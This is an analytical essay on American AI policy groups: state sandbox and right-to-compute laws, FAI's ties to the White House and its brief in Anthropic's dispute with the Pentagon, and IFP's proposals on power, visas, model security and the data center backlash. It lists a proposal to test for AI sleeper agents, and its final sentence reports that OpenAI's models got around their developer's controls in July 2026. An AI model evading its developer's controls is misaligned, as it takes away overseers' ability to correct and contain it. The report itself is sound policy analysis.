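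Utah's research has also led to new restrictions. The AI office studied mental health, gave legislators its recommendations and supported a law passed in 2025. The law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal data. Utah did roughly the learning that Thierer wanted from a moratorium without suspending its AI laws.

In one respect a sandbox is the opposite of permissionless innovation, because a company has to prove its case to officials before it starts, and they can withdraw their permission whenever they like. Free-market groups can still reasonably prefer a sandbox to the ordinary rules, which amount to a complete ban on AI prescriptions. But a sandbox leaves those rules in place for every company outside it, and a start-up without lawyers may find it harder to apply than an established company does.

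### What other states have done

| State | Measure | Outcome | Role of outside groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Right-to-compute law | Signed in April 2025 | Frontier Institute originated it |
| New Hampshire | Right-to-compute constitutional amendment | House rejected it in January 2026 | — |
| New Hampshire | Right-to-compute bill, HB 1124 | Sent for further study in 2026 | ALEC promoted it |
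| Ohio | Right-to-compute bill, HB 392 | Introduced in 2025 | — |
| Utah | AI sandbox | In force since 2024, amended in 2026 | — |
| Texas, Arizona, Delaware | Sandbox frameworks | Established by early 2026 | — |

New Hampshire's proposed amendment would have bound future legislatures, which Montana's statute cannot do, but the House killed it by voice vote, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists the ordinary bill as not having become law. These results suggest that a model bill and a sympathetic audience are not always enough to pass a law.

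Sandboxes have spread further, perhaps because they commit a state to less. ALEC also offers legislators a *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act*, which is not limited to AI. The Abundance Institute's role in Utah's program is harder to establish. Its office is in Salt Lake City and Koopman has held a state appointment, but neither fact shows that the institute shaped the law.

### Promoting some state laws while overriding others

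The Abundance Institute asks states to pass AI laws and Congress to stop them from enforcing many AI laws. These requests would rarely conflict. The House's 2025 moratorium exempted laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, which would probably have protected sandboxes and right-to-compute laws. Montana's act also, by its express terms, does not override federal law.

This combination has a principled defense. A strict California law can change a product sold in Montana, while Montana's right to compute leaves Californians free to keep their own rules. Someone who objects to one state governing the others can therefore support Montana's law and oppose California's. But this defense works only for laws whose effects cross state lines, so it gives Congress little reason to override a rule about how a local landlord or clinic uses AI. Permissive laws can also affect other states, because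 people anywhere in the country can download a dangerous open-weight model built in a permissive state.

Free-market groups recommend state experiments like Utah's sandbox, but Chilson admitted that the moratorium might have blocked laws like the chatbot law that Utah's AI office supported. The White House has also tried to stop child-safety bills on AI in Utah and Florida, both Republican-governed states, according to The Daily Signal. Governor Cox and Margaret Busse, who runs the Utah Department of Commerce, defended Utah's AI rules in an article that the department published under the title "Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence".

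## The Foundation for American Innovation and the Trump administration

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has its best access in the executive branch, while the Abundance Institute puts much of its effort into state legislatures. Dean Ball helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan shortly before he joined FAI, and two people from FAI's training program took AI jobs at the White House. FAI has also opposed the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic.

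### From Lincoln Labs to FAI

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later Lincoln Network, and at first mostly hosted events. It aimed to bring together Washington and Silicon Valley, which often misunderstood each other, according to Graves and Johnson's *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (2023). By the time it changed its name in April 2023, it also had a research staff and a team that built software. Graves and Johnson listed government modernization, breakthrough technologies and competition with China among its research subjects, but not AI. Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist, wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that FAI launched its AI policy program also in April 2023. He now directs that program.

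Zach Graves took over from co-founder Garrett Johnson about a year before the organization adopted its new name, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023). Graves's career connects four of the eight organizations, since he previously ran technology policy at R Street and worked at Cato, and he is treasurer of IFP's board, according to the National Security Institute's *Zach Graves*.

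FAI's staff nearly tripled in 2025, Trump's first year back in office. In a December letter to supporters, Graves wrote, "The scrappy outsider phase is over" (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025). In March 2026, FAI launched FAI Action, a sister organization that lobbies on energy and AI (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026).

### Dean Ball's career

Ball was at Mercatus in 2024, when he criticized California's SB 1047 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In 2025 he spent a few months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, and helped draft the AI Action Plan. By that autumn, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), he was a senior fellow there. In mid-2026 FAI announced that he was joining OpenAI as head of strategic futures and would stay on as a non-resident senior fellow.

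Ball joined FAI after the Action Plan came out, so his work on the plan is not evidence that FAI wrote federal policy. But FAI gained someone who knew how the White House made decisions and whom reporters wanted to quote. At FAI he testified to Congress about export controls. The Great American AI Act has a similar structure to his draft statute, "Be It Enacted".

### What the AI Action Plan recommends

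The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. It contains 103 recommendations in three parts, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The first part, on innovation, covers removing rules that hinder AI, training workers, testing models and getting federal agencies to use them. The second covers infrastructure, including data centers, electricity and chip manufacturing. The third covers diplomacy and security, including selling American AI abroad, controlling chip exports and preventing biological attacks.

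The plan relies on active government as much as deregulation. A strict libertarian could support its review of existing rules but would find it hard to support federal financing for AI exports. This mix suits FAI. According to FAI, it published a "Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook" a few months before the plan with IFP, the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation and American Compass, a conservative think tank that favors industrial policy.

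The day after the plan came out, Hammond said it matched recommendations from FAI staff on export controls, environmental permits, federal land and oversight of frontier developers. The plan's program to export American AI also matches a paper FAI had published in the months before, in which three outside researchers argued that American leadership in AI depended on spreading the whole range of American AI technology around the world.

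| Subject in the plan | Earlier proposal | Progress by August 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for data centers and power | FAI staff wanted faster environmental review | Two projects in a federal fast-track program, but no evidence yet of shorter waits |
| Federal land for data centers | FAI staff; IFP's special zones were similar | Energy Department chose four sites in a first round; no finished data center |
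| Chip export controls | FAI staff wanted them strengthened | No major revision of the Biden-era controls |
| Oversight of frontier developers | FAI staff wanted more of it | CAISI published several model evaluations; unclear how agencies use them |
| Exports of American AI | Outside authors published by FAI | 78 applications, but no chosen projects named |

These matches show that FAI and the White House wanted many of the same things, but not who persuaded whom. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites for data centers in April 2025, three months before the plan. The match on export controls held only partly in practice, since the Commerce Department later began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. Hammond had called an earlier chip deal with China "misguided" in an article for City Journal.

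The plan's results have been modest so far. The Wilson Center found that the administration had finished work on seven recommendations, partly carried out 54, and was still working on nine. The center could not verify any progress on the other 33. Most of the evidence was documents, such as guidance and requests for information, which agencies can produce quickly, while a power line needs money, permits and years of construction. Getting an idea into the plan may therefore be a smaller win for an organization than it appears.

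### Fellowships, dinners and draft bills

FAI also trains people who staff government through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, a part-time program in Washington for early- and mid-career professionals. Each round has had 20 fellows from government, think tanks, industry and academia. They hear from experts on subjects such as AI's energy needs, military implications and effects on families. The first round, in the summer of 2025, lasted six weeks and included simulations and a weekend retreat. Later rounds lasted eight weeks.

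Two of the first 20 fellows took AI jobs at the White House soon afterward. That is a high proportion for a six-week course, but FAI had picked people who already worked in policy, so the two might have got those jobs anyway. By the summer of 2026, about 60 people had completed the fellowship or were taking part. It may matter more in the long run, because those who stay in government will probably know whom to ask at FAI for help with a bill.

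The AI Policy Leadership Network, which began in 2026, is for more senior people. It has almost 40 members from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. FAI runs it with the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. Members attend private dinners in Washington and have traveled together to San Francisco to meet leaders in AI development. Because the dinners are off the record, outsiders can't tell what FAI staff or companies ask officials for.

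FAI's public events are livelier than those of most think tanks. An Inc. magazine profile called it the "Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right". Speakers at its November 2025 gala included Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor, and Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr. Galas give FAI's staff and donors a chance to talk to officials who are otherwise hard to reach.

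FAI staff also help write legislation. Research fellow Daniel King advised on the wording of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which targets unauthorized distillation, the training of a new model on the outputs of someone else's model. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill. King also recommended more funding for CAISI, which the Great American AI Act would provide.

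In 2026 FAI added a legal project called Frontier Legal Defense. FAI's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* says the project's leader, Tim Hwang, was general counsel of the AI company Inflection and was also Google's first global policy lead for AI. FAI's *Frontier Legal Defense* says the project plans to go to court against government overreach, concentrated power and established companies that use the law to keep out competitors. These aims could conflict, because a ruling that protects AI companies from officials may also protect the largest of those companies from everyone else.

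### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

FAI's sharpest conflict with the administration began over a Defense Department contract with Anthropic. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

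Hegseth then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government exclude suppliers whose products could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even though it had declared the company a risk.

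Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington for an emergency order late on March 11. Less than two hours later, FAI asked to file a brief in support, so its lawyers had clearly prepared in advance. Ball, IFP, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and several others also signed the brief. Cato joined civil liberties groups in a separate brief supporting Anthropic.

In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) accepted that Congress had given the department substantial power over supply chains, but argued that Congress had also set conditions for using it. Officials must consult each other, notify the supplier and let it respond, make written findings and inform Congress. One required finding is that less intrusive measures would not work. The department might, for instance, have let its contract with Anthropic end and bought a model from a competitor,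 without telling every contractor to avoid Anthropic.

The brief took no side on whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise, and it asked the court to "preserve lawful Pentagon power". This restraint probably made signing easier for an organization with friends in the administration. It was also good legal strategy, because judges are more willing to enforce a procedure than to overrule the military on what it needs in wartime.

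The strategy has not worked so far. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the exclusion, citing an "active military conflict." On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

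In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had reached the opposite result in a related case about a parallel designation. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. ABC News reported that her ruling remained in effect after the Washington court's decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

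Henderson's reading seems more natural. A saboteur hides what a product will do, while Anthropic stated its limits in the contract, so the department could plan around them or buy something else. The department's practical worry is still reasonable, because replacing a model that is part of many military systems takes months, and a dispute over what the contract allows could come at a very bad time.

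### Rules for selling AI to the government

FAI's staff also objected to new contract terms proposed by the General Services Administration, which runs the federal government's largest marketplace for commercial products. The clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", would change the terms on which every agency buys AI there. Ball wrote in his comments that the clause's flaws would undermine its own goals and the administration's. Hammond, Hwang and four colleagues objected in a separate comment that the clause tried to solve too many problems at once and ignored differences in use and risk.

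The second complaint applies the case for use-based regulation to government contracts. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarize public comments does not need the same safeguards as one that uses AI to decide who gets benefits. If a company sells the same version of its model to the government and the public, procurement rules that Congress never voted on may also shape the product the public uses.

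### The open voice policy and the range of views at FAI

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says its open voice policy allows staff to "openly disagree with their peers", as long as what they say is consistent with its work, values and mission. Many other think tanks expect their staff to support a single institutional position.

The foundation's experts differ, at least in emphasis, on export controls for chipmaking tools. Ball told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in late 2025 that the existing controls cost American companies a great deal while doing little to slow China down, and he proposed reforms. Hammond and King put more weight on tightening controls, and they supported a bill called the MATCH Act as the "missing piece" of American strategy. The two views may be compatible, since someone who thinks the existing controls have gaps could want to close them.

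They differ more in how they see AI itself. Hammond thinks today's frontier models are "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition" and may soon surpass people in every kind of thinking. He told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government had to act quickly to monitor what these systems can do, secure the computers that run them and adapt its own institutions. Ball prefers a government that mostly reacts. Joshua Levine's Cato paper on state and local rules is closer to Adam Thierer's views.

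Younger researchers have other worries. Blaine Dillingham works on surveillance and the danger that AI will concentrate power, and he also took the anti-pause side in a public debate about frontier models. Drayson writes in *Updates from the AI Team* that Vinny Pimpale studies how a large gap in AI capabilities between countries could undermine nuclear deterrence. Most of these disagreements seem to be about which dangers deserve attention, and few about whether companies should keep building more capable models.

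In November 2026 Hammond renamed FAI's AI program "Super Intelligence Policy". That September, an executive order had directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The new name looks like flattery, but Hammond did not adopt the administration's definition. He reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed systems that outperform human experts in several ways, and he advised this and future administrations not to apply it to "any old algorithm". The distinction is sensible, because a law that uses one term for spam filters and frontier models will probably regulate at least one of them badly.

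The open voice policy helps FAI as an organization that depends on access. Ball could attack the Pentagon's decision on television while colleagues worked with other officials on energy permits, and neither had to speak for the other. The policy also makes FAI harder to hold to account, because when staff argue for several different policies, FAI can point to whichever one the government adopts. FAI does sometimes take a position as an organization, as when it signed the Anthropic brief under its own name.

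### The part of the right that distrusts the technology industry

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) took the Pentagon's side. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that a company that sells to the military should not "dictate the terms of war". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that elected officials, not "profit-seeking corporations", should decide such matters. Thayer also noted that AFPI had filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. Nearly every technology group that filed a brief supported Anthropic, from trade associations to employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

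AFPI arguably has better connections than FAI. Half a dozen of Trump's cabinet secretaries have ties to it, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins helped found it, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million project on AI and workers, emphasizing manufacturing jobs, protecting children and keeping AI away from foreign adversaries. Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman who chairs it, had few specific ideas then for helping people whose jobs AI might change.

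Other populists object mainly to federal control. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene defended states' right to set their own AI policies while the White House was preparing its order against state laws. The Daily Herald reported that Trump's push to develop AI quickly had aligned his administration with the industry's leaders and alienated some of his prominent supporters. FAI's staff tend to see technology investors and founders as people who can help the country, and FAI invites them to dinner with officials.

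FAI and the populists share some common ground. Hammond has appeared on WarRoom, the program of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, to discuss AI and competition with China. Luke Hogg of FAI published a study of how 11 large American technology companies had operated in China in ways that he thought conflicted with American interests. Five of those companies, counting Google through its parent Alphabet, are on FAI's list of corporate supporters. Other FAI staff have argued for fully funding the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. FAI differs from the populists mostly in its confidence that more capable AI will be good for the country if government handles it well.

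### The revolving door

Ball's move to OpenAI raises an old objection to people moving between government, think tanks and companies. An official or think-tank employee who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to offend one. The company that hires him gets his knowledge of how officials think, and if he keeps his think-tank title, his arguments may look more independent than they are. OpenAI is also one of FAI's corporate supporters, as are Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

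People also move from the technology industry into government. The Daily Herald reported that David Sacks was still an active technology investor while he served as the White House's AI adviser. Michael Kratsios, who runs the office where Ball worked, was an executive at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Officials, their advisers and people at the companies who know each other from previous jobs may come to share assumptions that none of them question, even if nobody is trying to do a favor.

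The usual reply is that government badly needs people who understand AI, and most of them work in or near the industry. A ban on such moves would leave officials depending on lobbyists for technical advice. Ball also has a better record of independence than the objection implies. He had publicly argued for light regulation for years before OpenAI hired him. A few months before the move, he signed a brief supporting Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, against the administration he had recently served.

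That record helps, but it doesn't settle the matter. A ruling for Anthropic would have protected every AI company that sells to the Pentagon, including OpenAI, and Ball's opposition to licensing suits his new employer. The concern remains even if he is sincere, because a company can hire people who already agree with it and give them more time and money to make their case. FAI publishes a list of its supporters and openly announced Ball's new job, but someone reading one of his articles may never see either. A line on the article itself saying that he works for OpenAI would be more useful.

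## The Institute for Progress on compute, talent and security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which has worked with FAI on several projects, wants government to approve power plants faster and admit more foreign scientists. It also wants government to lend money to energy companies, give data centers priority for turbines, and pay for research that companies neglect. Most free-market groups would accept much of the first two proposals but dislike the others. IFP's staff argue that regulation holds back some of what an AI boom needs and that markets won't supply the rest.

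### Progress studies and the case for public programs

Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded IFP in 2022 to bring the ideas of progress studies to Washington. Tyler Cowen of Mercatus and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, had proposed the name "progress studies" in 2019. People in the movement tend to complain about both slow permits and timid public research, so they don't fit neatly on either side of arguments about the size of government.

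Stapp is now chief executive and Tim Fist is president. Janet Egan directs work on emerging technology, and Jeremy Neufeld directs work on immigration. Watney left in 2026 to run public policy at Coefficient Giving, an early backer of IFP, according to the foundation's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He once explained that IFP looks for issues that are neither totally obscure nor the subject of loud activism, because Congress is most likely to act on issues that stay off the front page. That approach suits environmental-review rules far better than data centers, which became a major issue in the 2026 elections.

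*Preparing for Launch* is the Institute for Progress's (IFP) fullest statement of its views on AI. It gives two reasons not to leave AI to the market. Companies have little incentive to develop treatments they can't patent or to check whether published studies hold up. They also have too little incentive to prevent harms that fall mostly on other people. The paper also argues that government should pay to have defensive uses of AI developed sooner, because the order of inventions matters. For example, a model that can find software flaws helps whichever side uses it first, attackers or defenders.

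This conflicts with Adam Thierer's view that officials can't know what people will do with a technology. If they can't, they will also struggle to choose which technologies should come first. IFP partly agrees, and notes that John von Neumann foresaw much of what semiconductors would do but was badly wrong about cheap nuclear power. It wants government to measure AI's abilities closely and prepare responses in advance, so that officials can act once a danger becomes clear. This requires less of officials than forecasting does, though they would still have to decide which responses to prepare.

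### Power and special compute zones

IFP began its series *Compute in America* in June 2024 with the goals of building AI data centers in the United States, powering them with new energy technologies, and securing the models inside. The last part, *Special Compute Zones*, came out soon after President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. In it, Fist and Arnab Datta proposed regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A 5-gigawatt cluster would use as much electricity as about four million American homes and be around 50 times larger than the biggest AI cluster at the time. They expected AI data centers worldwide to need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, somewhat more than Japan generates on average.

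The institute's figures show why AI companies care more about getting power quickly than about getting it cheaply. Building a data center cost about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity for each chip cost about $552 a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore cost the owner about as much as leaving the chip idle for 18 days a year.

Electricity can take much longer than 18 days to arrive. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the United States was building about 500 miles of line a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. In *Compute in America* and a talk to an AI safety group, Datta blamed the risk of lawsuits for much of the delay, citing the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line, which spent about a decade in the approval process. A company can avoid the grid by generating power on site, and a gas plant can take as little as three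 years to build. But GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold its production beyond 2030.

Fist and Datta also have high hopes for advanced geothermal power, which uses drilling methods from the oil and gas industry. They calculate that if three wells produce 10 megawatts, a 5-gigawatt cluster needs 1,500 wells, which the industry could easily drill in five years. The calculation is sound but assumes the technology works at scale. The pilot project they cite produced 3.5 megawatts, and a single cluster would need more than 1,400 times as much.

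Fist and Datta wanted the president to appoint one official to coordinate all this and to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put defense-related orders ahead of others. Turbine and transformer makers would have to serve data centers first. The act also allows federal lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and they thought this provision might let the federal government override state environmental rules and local zoning.

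### Environmental review

Many of the proposed zones would be on federal land, where local governments have less control. But building there triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions before approving them. NEPA hinders projects mostly through delay and lawsuits over whether an agency studied enough. It doesn't forbid pollution, and laws such as the Clean Water Act would still apply without it.

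IFP's main remedy is to exempt steps that do little or no physical damage. A company that wants a federal loan for a small nuclear reactor might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before the review ends and it can draw on the loan. Exempting design work and early purchases seems sensible, since design work doesn't harm wildlife, and it would let the government release money in stages.

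Other suggestions are harder to defend. Fist and Datta noted that agencies can keep reviews of classified projects secret, which makes it harder for opponents to sue because they can't see the details. Secrecy may be necessary for a weapons site, but using it to prevent lawsuits over an ordinary power plant would deprive neighbors of information about their air and water.

Federal policy on permits has moved much closer to IFP's position, though it is hard to tell how much IFP contributed. Thomas Hochman of FAI called in early January 2025 for the president to rescind the White House's NEPA regulations and replace them with simpler guidance, and Trump ordered this on his first day back in office, according to FAI. Hochman and IFP's Aidan Mackenzie then wrote a paper on how to carry out the order, which could have influenced only the steps that followed. In July 2025 Trump also told agencies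 to look for NEPA exemptions for large data centers. Biden and Trump both opened federal land to AI companies, and Trump dropped the clean-energy requirement that IFP had criticized in Biden's order. By August 2026 nobody had finished a data center on that land.

### Visas for scientists and engineers

Neufeld wants to change how the United States selects skilled immigrants and how many it admits. Companies compete for 85,000 H-1B work visas a year. For a long time, the government chose among applications at random when there were too many, and Neufeld proposed choosing on merit instead. He would also let foreign graduates of American universities work longer before they need another visa, and make more people eligible for the O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no annual limit.

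The H-1B lottery provides unusually good evidence of how foreign workers affect companies, because luck decides which companies get them. The economists Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared companies that won and lost in two lotteries in the 2000s. They found that winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a company's patents, and that the new workers largely displaced others. But Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner looked only at start-ups and found that those that won more visas were more likely to raise money and go public, and received more patents.

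Both results can be true if a visa is worth much more to some employers than to others. That supports Neufeld's case for better selection more than it supports simply issuing more visas. However, neither study is about AI, and a few exceptional researchers could matter more than any average suggests.

The government has begun to favor some H-1B applicants over others, but in a way that serves AI poorly. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security finalized a rule that gives workers at higher wage levels up to four entries in the visa lottery. Those levels compare workers with others in the same occupation and region, so a senior worker in a modestly paid field can get four entries while a young AI engineer who earns far more gets one. Three months earlier, Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, which a large AI company can afford much more easily than a start-up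 or a university laboratory. IFP had also asked for easier visas, but the AI Action Plan included nothing on skilled immigration. The administration has resisted IFP more on this subject than on any of its other main ones.

### Protecting models and data centers

Training a leading model is very expensive, but a thief who copies its trained parameters, or weights, can run it fairly cheaply. The developer loses some sales, but if a foreign military uses the stolen model, most of the harm falls on other people. A company that pays for enough security to stop state-backed hackers also risks falling behind a competitor that doesn't. Fist and Datta call this a market failure, which is probably their best argument for government involvement.

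Fist and Datta propose that companies in the special zones get faster permits and help with financing in return for protecting their models against the most capable attackers. The companies would start by meeting existing standards, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors. Fist and Datta admit that these standards are not enough, so they also want intelligence agencies to stage practice attacks on data centers, track chip shipments and screen employees.

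This trade works only if the government has something to offer. If it speeds up permits for every large data center, as Trump's July 2025 order was meant to do, a company can get most of the benefit without accepting the security terms. Screening could also conflict with Neufeld's goals, because many of the researchers he wants to attract are citizens of other countries and may struggle to pass.

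Later in 2025 IFP published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of science and security projects proposed by outside experts. The first set had sixteen projects, according to *16 concrete ambitious AI project proposals*, a post on an effective altruism forum.

| Project | Authors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Patchlight | Miles Brundage | Use advanced AI to give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity |
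| The Great Refactor | Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry | Automatically remove a common class of memory errors from important open-source code |
| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Sella Nevo | Protect American AI from attacks by foreign states |
| Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Simon Grimm | Collect the genetic data needed to detect new outbreaks |
| Preventing AI Sleeper Agents | Evan Miyazono | Have the Defense Department lead large-scale tests of whether models are reliable |

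IFP thinks defensive technology may be enough in cybersecurity but not in parts of biology, where IFP would also restrict access. It would start with companies that make synthetic DNA, which it thinks should check their orders and customers. IFP acknowledges that the AI Action Plan had already called for such checks.

The closest match in later policy is the federal GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse of July 2026, whose purpose is much like Operation Patchlight's. But by then Anthropic's Mythos had given officials an obvious reason to act, with or without Brundage's essay. IFP says it has since asked for more proposals, this time including ideas for adapting institutions to advanced AI.

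### The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook

IFP put much of this agenda into *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), which it published with FAI and other conservative groups. Neufeld's chapter proposes recruiting top scientists through a "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the program that brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Grimm wrote about detecting pathogens and Tao Burga about conditions on exports of AI chips. Other chapters cover medical manufacturing and tests of hypersonic weapons.

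*Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a chapter also included, repeats the warning that spending on AI infrastructure will achieve little if others can steal the results. The wording barely needed to change for a conservative audience, because a plan to build power plants and keep secrets from China appeals to nationalists as well as to people who care mostly about growth. Visas for foreign scientists are also easier to defend as recruitment for a national project.

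After the White House asked for ideas for the Action Plan, IFP sorted more than 4,700 recommendations from the responses into a searchable database, the *AI Action Plan Database* (2025). Congressional aides and others could use it even if they disagreed with IFP's own proposals.

### The revolt against data centers

Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centers. Maine's legislature had already passed an 18-month pause on those above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after legislators refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a pause, which covers projects above 50 megawatts. In *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, Data Center Watch (2026) counted bills to restrict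 data centers in 14 state legislatures.

The governors elected in the midterms in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had all promised to stop or pause data center construction, and the winners in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. Stock and Thornton (2026) reported that states whose new governors had made such promises account for about 40 percent of the country's pending capacity. Voters had also approved, or were on track to approve, 46 local measures that stall development, including at least 17 bans on large data centers. Some governors will probably scale back their promises once they have to give up particular projects and the taxes those projects pay.

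Residents worry mostly about their bills, their water and the noise. Hochul said progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Whether bills rise depends heavily on who pays for the grid. Suppose a utility has to recover $100 million a year for new lines built for a data center. If it spreads the cost over two million households, each pays $50 a year. If the data center pays, households owe nothing extra, and they may save money if it also helps pay for older lines.

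Fist and Datta's figures give residents another reason to worry. A company that would rather pay double for electricity than leave its chips idle for three weeks can outbid almost anyone for power. Because a power line lasts for decades and the chips last only about four years, other customers could end up paying for the line if the company leaves early.

Water use varies more by location because it depends on the cooling system and the local supply. Grossmann (2026) thinks better regulation is possible but warns, in the Niskanen Center's *Data center expansion and the AI backlash*, that powerful people tend to push harms onto those who can't object. The November votes suggest that many of those affected can object.

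Thierer and Ed Tarnowski argue against data center restrictions in the R Street Institute's *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* (2026). They mainly criticize Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, who celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 and then signed some of the country's strictest data center standards in August 2026. They argue that data centers are as beneficial as before and that only the polls have changed. They blame misinformation about water and energy for much of the opposition, and warn that China keeps building while American states slow down.

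They are right that Shapiro changed his position, and they accept that communities have some legitimate questions. But false claims about water don't make worries about bills unfounded, and competition with China is a poor answer to the question of who will pay for a substation. R Street's argument is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a rule that makes developers pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Hochul wants such a rule. She also wants to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, which carries her announcement.

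New York's order also resembles Thierer's learning-period moratorium, since Hochul and Thierer both think officials know too little. But Hochul suspended construction instead of rules, for up to a year, while the state learns about data centers.

IFP's 2025 plan addresses some of the residents' complaints. A data center that generates its own power needs fewer new lines, so it burdens other customers less, though its gas turbines would still pollute the air nearby. The parts of the plan that limit local control look worse now than they did in 2025. If the federal government used a defense law to override zoning in a county that had just voted for a ban, it would probably anger opponents further, and the next Congress could respond by changing the law.

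### Libertarian and safety objections

A libertarian would call much of this industrial policy for some of the richest companies in the world. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment. Companies with that much money can finance their own power plants. Putting data centers first in line for turbines also makes hospitals and towns wait longer, and officials have no good way to know which customer needs a turbine most.

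Fist and Datta reply that government causes much of the risk it would be sharing, because investors can't predict how long a permit will take. That is a good reason to fix permits but a weak one for loans, which would be less necessary once permits were predictable. They also argue that a new kind of reactor or geothermal plant needs someone to bear the risk of the first few projects. But they themselves say that technology companies have the money, and that only Amazon had put much of it directly into new energy technology, so a libertarian could fairly ask why taxpayers should take that risk before the companies do.

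IFP shares some libertarian instincts about AI itself. It accepts the criticism that licensing every model above a compute threshold would be "brittle, top-down control". It would rather fund defenses than require permission, although a program that dictates which customers turbine makers serve is also fairly top-down.

People worried about AI safety object instead that larger clusters bring dangerous systems sooner. IFP usually replies that companies will build the clusters somewhere, and that the United States can protect and oversee them better than the Gulf states can. This argument is persuasive about theft but less so about models that misbehave on their own, because keeping Chinese hackers out of a data center doesn't stop a model inside it from getting around its developer's controls, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

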